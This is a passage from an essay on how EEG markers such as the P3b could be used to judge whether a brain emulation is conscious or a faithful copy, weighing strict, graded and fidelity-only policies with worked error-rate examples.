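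Chis-Ciure proposes that a success should support a claim only if a failure would have counted against it, and that researchers should decide which claims a failure would count against before they see the results. If the builders would blame any missing P3b on the head model, a P3b that does appear supports only the head model, not deeper claims about the emulation.

The plan for the woman's emulation could name the checks and their pass marks in advance. For example, a P3b below 1 microvolt could count against the claim that the builders copied her brain faithfully if the analysis recovers the artificial source, the emulated woman counts the words correctly, and the response to a simulated pulse is as complex as the original woman's was. The builders could still repair the emulation, but by Chis-Ciure's reasoning the repaired version is a successor, which inherits support only for the parts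 that stayed the same. If the builders changed the receptors until the P3b appeared, they would need to test the new version on something else.

### Requiring every marker

The strictest policy would accept an emulation as conscious only if it showed all four markers. The best argument for this policy is the harm that could follow from wrongly accepting an emulation as conscious. Chandaria and colleagues, writing about AI systems, warn that treating an unconscious system as conscious could divert resources from people and animals, and that giving it rights could make it harder to monitor and test. With emulations, a person might also give up their biological life, believing they would wake up as one.

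The main risk of requiring a marker is that conscious emulations would be denied moral standing, because conscious people often fail such tests. *Neurophysiological Indicators of Residual Cognitive Capacity in the Minimally Conscious State* tested whether the P3, the family of waves that includes the P3b, was larger when people did a task than when they listened passively. The difference was statistically significant in only 11 of 20 healthy people in one task and 17 of 20 in a counting task. The first task also missed 67 per cent of patients who could follow commands at the bedside.

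Suppose each of the four markers has a miss rate of 15 per cent, as in the counting task. (Nobody has measured comparable rates for all four.) If the misses are independent, 52 per cent of conscious people (0.85⁴) would show all four markers, and the policy would wrongly reject the other 48 per cent. With the 45 per cent miss rate of the other task, it would wrongly reject 91 per cent.

The misses may not be independent, since a person whose mind wanders could fail to show several markers at once. In the table, every marker has a miss rate of 15 per cent, and only how often the misses coincide varies.

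| How the misses are related | Conscious people wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 60% |
| They are independent | 48% |
| A shared lapse removes all four markers in 10% of people, and other misses are independent | 28% |
| They always coincide | 15% |

In the third row, each marker must be missed in 5.6 per cent of the other 90 per cent of people for its overall miss rate to reach 15 per cent. The chance that a person shows all four markers is then 0.9 × 0.944⁴, or about 72 per cent.

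Correlation between the markers makes requiring all four less harmful, but it can also make it less useful. Suppose a system without conscious access shows each marker 30 per cent of the time. If the markers are independent, it shows all four less than 1 per cent of the time. If they always occur together, it shows all four 30 per cent of the time, so requiring all four prevents no more false positives than requiring one.

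Comparing each emulation with its original avoids some false rejections, because a person who never had a detectable P3b should have an emulation without one. But equivalence tests can still produce them. If the woman and her emulation had each completed five sessions instead of ten, a perfect copy would pass the P3b test only about three-quarters of the time. It would pass all four of four equally reliable, independent tests less than a third of the time.

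The policy also can't prevent the mistake that a sceptic fears most. A faithful copy without experiences would show all four markers and pass.

Doctors who assess unresponsive patients use nearly the opposite rule. *EAN guideline on coma and disorders of consciousness* (Kondziella et al., 2020) tells them never to classify a patient from a single assessment. In one study of 123 patients, a single behavioural assessment gave the wrong diagnosis in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for five assessments. The guideline also warns that failing to follow commands does not prove that a patient is unconscious. If a patient seems unresponsive but follows commands in a scanner, doctors should treat the patient as conscious rather than dismiss the result as a false positive.

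Like doctors, investigators testing brain emulations can treat negative results cautiously and repeat their tests. But they can't simply adopt doctors' confidence in positive results, because doctors already know that their patients belong to a species whose members are normally conscious.

### Treating the markers as graded evidence

A more flexible policy lets each marker raise or lower the probability that an emulation is conscious, so one missing marker doesn't settle the question. Investigators then have to state their assumptions, and they can choose how much confidence to require. Bayne and colleagues note that when the moral stakes are high, some people may accept weaker evidence, or prefer a test that wrongly includes some unconscious systems to one that wrongly excludes conscious ones. A low probability of consciousness might be enough to stop someone from deleting an emulation,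 while a person deciding whether to give up their body might want a much higher one.

With a low threshold, this policy may grant moral standing to an unconscious emulation, and with a high one it may deny standing to a conscious emulation. Counting the same evidence several times makes either error more likely. In the previous section's example, a conscious emulation had a 90 per cent chance of showing a marker and an unconscious one had a 30 per cent chance. One missing marker then lowers the probability of consciousness from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Four independent misses would lower it to about 0.04 per cent, but if one fault caused all four, the probability should stay close to 12.5 per cent.

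Chandaria and colleagues assume in their model that indicators at the same level of description are independent, given whether the system has the relevant organisation. That assumption could be badly wrong for the four markers. They also distinguish a test that cannot apply to a system from one that applies but whose result has a competing explanation. A missing P3b during a distracting task is an example of the second, so it shouldn't lower the probability much.

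### Using the markers only to check the copy

The most modest policy is to use the markers to judge how well the builders copied the brain, and to leave the question of whether the emulation has experiences to other arguments. A major advantage is that people who disagree about consciousness can use the same test. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting their minimum criteria for a brain emulation does not show that the emulation is faithful or accurate, so builders need further tests of this kind anyway.

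People might treat the fidelity score as proof of whether a copy is conscious. They might then grant moral standing to a high-scoring copy that isn't conscious, or feel free to delete a copy because it scored low. Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing the technology. If a team runs fifty versions of the woman and deletes all but the one that best matches her P3b, some of the deleted copies may have been conscious. The same worry applies to the copies that investigators start and stop during their checks.

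This still seems the best of the three policies, provided that failing a fidelity test never removes an emulation's protection by itself. Given the redundancy argument, a matching marker is limited evidence of experience, and a missing marker has too many possible explanations other than a lack of experience to justify denying moral standing.

### Testing the pattern across conditions

Even for checking a copy, a single P3b is a weak test. A better test is how the responses change when experimenters vary the word's visibility and its importance to the task. The table shows the results expected from a typical healthy person, and therefore from most good emulations. "High" and "low" refer to the two activity states in ignition.

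| Word | Early visual response | P3b | Late activity on single trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible, relevant | Present | Large | Nearly all high |
| Clearly visible, irrelevant | Present | Absent or small (disputed) | Nearly all high (disputed) |
| Near threshold, relevant | Present, and similar on seen and missed trials | Large when seen, small when missed | Some high, some low, few in between (disputed) |
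| Near threshold, irrelevant | Present | Absent or small | Some high, some low, few in between (disputed) |
| Well below threshold, relevant | Present, perhaps weaker | Absent (disputed) | Nearly all low |
| Clearly visible, but unexpected and unnoticed | Present | Absent | Nearly all low (disputed) |

Most researchers who have studied visible but irrelevant stimuli think that the P3b depends on relevance. Evidence from touch supports this view. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* found that faint touches produced no larger a P3b when they were irrelevant to the task than when people received a series of touches without reporting them. It also describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which the P3b tracked awareness when people had to detect a touch, but not when they had to match touches to pictures, a task in which the absence of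 a touch mattered as much as its presence.

*Transient Attention Gates Access Consciousness* defends the link between the P3 and access, but only for images shown in rapid streams. A target that people can't identify in such a stream produces hardly any P3, and if they report the next item by mistake, that item produces the P3 instead. In both cases people are trying to report something, so this evidence doesn't show that a visible but irrelevant word should produce a P3b. The face that Hense and colleagues' participants saw while counting rectangles is a better reason for doubt, because it produced late positive waves even though it was irrelevant to the task.

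The P3b below threshold is labelled "disputed" because Pitts and colleagues recorded a small wave for unseen colours. The labels in the last column reflect disagreement over whether late activity splits into two states. The evidence for a split is stronger when people have a task, though van Rooyen's reanalysis weakened that evidence too.

The last row is disputed because people may see more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who denied noticing an unexpected stimulus could, as a group, report its location, colour and shape better than chance. They also tended to say "no" when unsure whether they had noticed anything. They may therefore have had faint experiences on some of the "unnoticed" trials.

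These disputes matter less for checking a copy than for deciding what it experiences. The standard for checking the copy is the woman's own results in the six conditions, even if they don't look like the table.

A whole pattern can also help investigators find a fault:

- If relevant and irrelevant words produce the same P3b, the emulation may not have understood the instructions.
- If the early responses are normal but all the late activity is missing, the emulation may be in the wrong state or have the wrong receptors.
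- If late activity grows smoothly with visibility and never splits, but the woman's own recordings showed a split, the emulation may lack the second stable state.

Koch suggests testing whether the markers in an artificial system follow the contrasts seen in biological ones and respond the same way to interventions. Investigators could add a simulated sedative and see whether the late responses fade as they would in a person.

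Investigators should combine the differences between the emulation and the woman into one score, rather than require the emulation to match her pattern in every cell of the table. The table has 18 cells, and if a perfect copy had a 95 per cent chance of matching her in each, independently, it would match in all of them only about 40 per cent of the time. To choose the pass mark, investigators could treat some of the woman's own sessions as if they had come from an emulation, compare them with the rest, and set the mark so that her own sessions would pass 95 per cent of the time. That would take many more sessions than the ten she gave to a single task, and she would have to complete them all before her death.
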